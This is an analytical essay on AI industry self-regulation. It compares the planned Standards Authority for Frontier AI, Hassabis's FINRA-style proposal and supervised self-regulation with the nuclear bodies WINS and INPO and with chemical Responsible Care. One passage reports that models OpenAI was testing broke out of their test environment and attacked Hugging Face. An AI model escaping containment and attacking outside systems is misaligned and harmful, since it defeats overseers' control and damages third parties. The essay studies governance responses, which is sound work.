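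Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its standards. FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, can fine or expel its members.

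Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight as well. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's report, says their plan changed because a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The most relevant part of the plan for security practice is the scheme to certify auditors and auditing organisations. Nobody currently decides who is competent to inspect an AI company, so the scheme would fill a gap. But SAFA would certify auditors, whereas WINS certifies the people who manage security every day. An AI company could therefore pass its audit without any of its own security staff holding a qualification.

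Much else is undecided. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had not settled who could join, and it did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to take part in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA's standards will make it harder for smaller companies to compete. The group had also discussed METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, although it had not yet approached everyone on its list. If she took the post, SAFA would need to keep her out of any decision about certifying METR.

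There is also a case against creating another body. One person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. Meserole had made a narrower argument in June, when he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information because building on trusted relationships would be faster. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in the outcome. His argument is convincing for warnings about attacks, which the FMF's members already exchange, but not for peer review or staff certification, because the FMF has no existing programmes for either.

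## Which parts of the model would transfer to AI companies

AI companies could copy WINS's workshops, guides and staff training fairly easily, because these need little more than people willing to compare practices. Peer review is harder to copy. US nuclear companies accept tough outside safety reviews from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but INPO has the backing of chief executives, an insurer and a regulator, which WINS lacks.

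Published proposals for AI mostly borrow from INPO, the IAEA or FINRA. None appears to name WINS, so there is no literature on whether its method would suit AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum came close to naming it in May 2026, when it suggested drawing on aviation and nuclear energy to design ways to share information. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) covers nuclear security, but its subject is how AI might help people protect or attack nuclear sites.

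Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, make a broader case for learning from aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry and make five recommendations to industry consortia such as the FMF and two to national regulators. They argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise to address new risks without overburdening the companies. But governments regulate both industries tightly, so neither shows that voluntary schemes work without regulation.

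WINS's method rests on four conditions:

- One company's failure harms the others, so each has a reason to help its peers.
- People can discuss their practices without revealing secrets or breaking competition law.
- A regulator already sets a minimum, so a voluntary body can work above it.
- There are enough practitioners and sites for people to learn from one another.

### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

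Many scholars doubt that much of nuclear history applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and collects the objections to doing so. Critics argue that AI is a general-purpose technology while a nuclear weapon has one use, and that software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. They add that private companies lead AI development, that the technology changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers, whereas governments agreed about the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

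Most of these objections apply to proposals for an "IAEA for AI", which would have to check what states and companies are doing. They apply less to a body like WINS, which inspects only when a host invites it. Security lapses such as propped-open doors happen in data centres as well as in reactors. The pace of change is a bigger problem, since WINS's guides would be of little use to AI companies if left unrevised for years.

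Hatz notes that copying model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but when a thief copies weights, the originals stay on the owner's servers, so the owner may never notice the theft. An AI version of WINS would therefore need to focus more on detecting theft.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because there is something to learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Some differences also favour AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each nuclear good under export control has six to 59 manufacturers.

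### Shared harm from one company's failure

Nuclear companies have good reason to care about one another's mistakes. Camacho (2026) recalls in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the 2011 Fukushima accident halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a rare, widely reported catastrophe would damage the whole industry's reputation with a public already pessimistic about AI.

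AI companies also face the same attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single AI company can handle the threat from hostile states.

AI companies compete much more directly than most nuclear operators do. A customer who loses confidence in one company's model can switch to another's, so one company's security failure may benefit its rivals. Not all AI companies accept that they need common rules, as Meta and Nvidia showed by opposing new regulation. AI companies share an interest in preventing a catastrophe, but only partly share an interest in preventing the smaller breaches that could lead to one.

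WINS's founders tried to act before a disaster made the shared danger obvious, whereas the new AI bodies are forming after a warning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). According to 李, the incident added urgency to the plans for SAFA. The debate was already under way, because Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a standards body a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

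AI companies could still organise themselves before a catastrophe, which few industries have done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of medicines, which the United States did not require to be approved before sale until after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Its leaders supported a 1926 US law that made some certification compulsory, because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards.

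### Talking without giving away secrets or breaking competition law

Howsley argues that nuclear managers can compare ways of working without describing their fences, and his argument applies to much of AI security. A company can explain how quickly it removes access when an engineer changes teams, or how it encourages junior staff to challenge a director who wants to skip a check, without revealing how its models work. The FMF's agreement suggests that rivals can also exchange material that is far more sensitive than this once they have agreed on terms.

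Some practices are closer to trade secrets. For example, a rival might learn something about how a company trains its models from the way its researchers move weights between computers. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of US nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex safety and security technology required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI companies would do better to start with management and staff behaviour, which are WINS's main subjects.

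Competition law is a smaller obstacle for WINS's workshops than for a body that punishes its members. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties companies in an industry can impose on one another. Workshops impose no penalties, but rivals could still get into legal trouble if they discussed launch dates or what they pay their security staff, so they would need an agreed agenda and a chair who stopped such talk.

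There is demand for this kind of exchange. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security. Sharing information and incidents, including security lessons, ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies would benefit less from sharing lessons than from some other priorities, such as audits.

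### A regulator that sets the minimum

WINS can take a gentle approach because nuclear operators also answer to regulators. For safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets numerical limits. A reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that AI developers should also have to prove that they keep risks below set limits, and that the proof could include evidence of their security practices and safety culture.

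Security rules for AI companies are less settled than those for nuclear operators. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately from cyberattack, but the US government has mostly acted case by case. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Thomas (2026) describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

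A firm minimum standard of security is the condition that AI companies meet least well. Without one, the companies that most need help face no penalty for staying away from a voluntary body, and those that attend may treat a workshop as proof that they take security seriously.

A voluntary body could still start work before the rules are complete, and its guides could help governments write them, as WINS's guides seem to have done in Zambia. RAND, a research organisation that studied seven US security regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries, warned that overly strict requirements could create barriers for small AI companies. A free guide and course from such a body would lower the cost of meeting a new rule.

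### Enough peers to learn from

WINS has more than 10,000 members, while the FMF has six. If a speaker at a WINS workshop describes a failure at "a site I once worked at", few people in the room can guess which site it was. In a group of six AI companies, the others may quickly work out which company an engineer is describing. That makes it harder to speak frankly, and confidentiality rules help only if people trust their competitors to keep them.

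WINS recruits people rather than companies, and an AI version could do the same. Its members might include security staff from large and small AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers, university laboratories and evaluators. It could also invite people from banks and nuclear sites, who have dealt with dishonest insiders for much longer. WINS's plays and invented scenarios would be especially useful because the field is so small.

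A small group does have an advantage in putting pressure on its members. King and Lenox explain that in a small group, one or two members may value the common benefit enough to contribute more than their share. A company that does nothing is also more likely to be noticed. A group of six is therefore better suited to INPO's method than to WINS's.

### Why INPO is the stronger design

INPO monitors operating data from US nuclear plants and periodically visits the plants, according to Camacho. Its reviews cover all aspects of how a company runs a reactor. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO also passes good practices from one plant to others.

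The results of a plant evaluation stay out of the press, but the company's peers see them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that nuclear companies' chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. Those with poorly performing plants have to explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

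A bad evaluation can also cost money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that INPO's inspections influence the premiums charged by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer. The companies it insures also own it, so they have a direct interest in preventing one another's losses.

Finally, INPO can turn to the regulator. King and Lenox report that it has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They think the threat of going to the regulator may explain INPO's success, whereas Claims Journal credits private reviews and the involvement of chief executives rather than federal power. The two explanations are compatible, because executives have more reason to answer their colleagues' questions if the NRC could question them next.

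US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years before 2010. INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement, but a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled its effects and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so members can see a return on good practice. Companies can rarely see such a return on security, because they may never know that they deterred a thief.

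INPO membership is voluntary. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Oklo, a start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join as early as 2026.

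INPO's supplier programme has 11 members, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Many start-ups have only designs so far, and insurers may push them to join once they have reactors to insure. But these companies were founded after Three Mile Island, and some see INPO as more red tape. An AI body that relied on goodwill could expect the same response from new developers.

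### A voluntary scheme without sanctions

The chemical industry tried regulating itself without requiring outside checks like INPO's. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a company but, by the time of King and Lenox's study, never had.

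King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, although the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is safer to conclude that joining did not speed up improvement than that it slowed companies down. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their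 emissions look higher by comparison.

The study suggests two dangers for AI companies: a poor performer can join a scheme to look respectable, and an industry worried about its reputation can try to improve public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. WINS mostly avoids the first danger because its free membership is for individuals and is weak evidence about their employers. Its newer corporate membership is riskier, since a company can display the logo without passing a review. An AI body should not let a company display its logo unless outsiders have examined the company's security.

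The chemical industry changed its programme, Responsible Care. Responding to the findings, it told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He wrote that effective schemes have pressure from governments or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. WINS is good at providing a forum, but an AI body would have to get the pressure and checks elsewhere.

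### The case for a supervised self-regulatory organisation

Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 would supply both. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted a body modelled on FINRA to be running by the end of the year. AI companies would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. SiliconANGLE reported that once the tests had proved effective, companies would have to pass them to sell in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if testing revealed major risks.

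Fortune (2026) called the idea politically astute, because the Trump administration had said it did not want to license AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted the idea with Amodei's call for a federal agency with the power from the first day to block a release, and with Altman's call for an international forum based on the IAEA.

In the supervised body Thomas describes, membership would be compulsory and a government agency would approve the rules. If the industry failed to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write its own. Thomas argues that the body could write rules faster than a government department and could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would not let a department do. Congress would have to pass a law to make the rules binding and to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law.

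The obvious objection is that the largest companies would control the body and use it to keep out competitors. Thomas would address this by giving independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are less confident that this would be enough, because public members' interests can shift over time. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

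They would therefore fund the writing of the standards only with money from outside the industry. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, which would spread the cost and weaken any one developer's influence. WINS's reliance on government funding seems to be an advantage here, because no operator can threaten to withdraw most of WINS's income.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. WINS reduces this danger by not collecting its members' secrets, but a body that tests models cannot do the same. They add that there is no settled science for testing frontier models, and that a certificate soon goes out of date because models keep changing. They instead recommend continuous monitoring and certifying companies' processes, which would bring the body's work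 closer to the everyday practices that WINS teaches.

Under its founders' current plan, SAFA would lack the government supervisor that both analyses describe as important. Its certified outside auditors would still give it an advantage over the original Responsible Care, as long as companies acted on the auditors' findings.

Thomas also proposes a scheme much closer to the WINS Academy, in which each developer would appoint safety officers. The officers would meet in a cross-company committee and could warn the board directly about new risks. Those who signed off on important evaluations might need a licence, which they could keep if they changed employers. If the people who protect model weights needed a similar licence, AI companies would have a reason to pay for their training. WINS's certificate is voluntary and has given few nuclear employers that reason.
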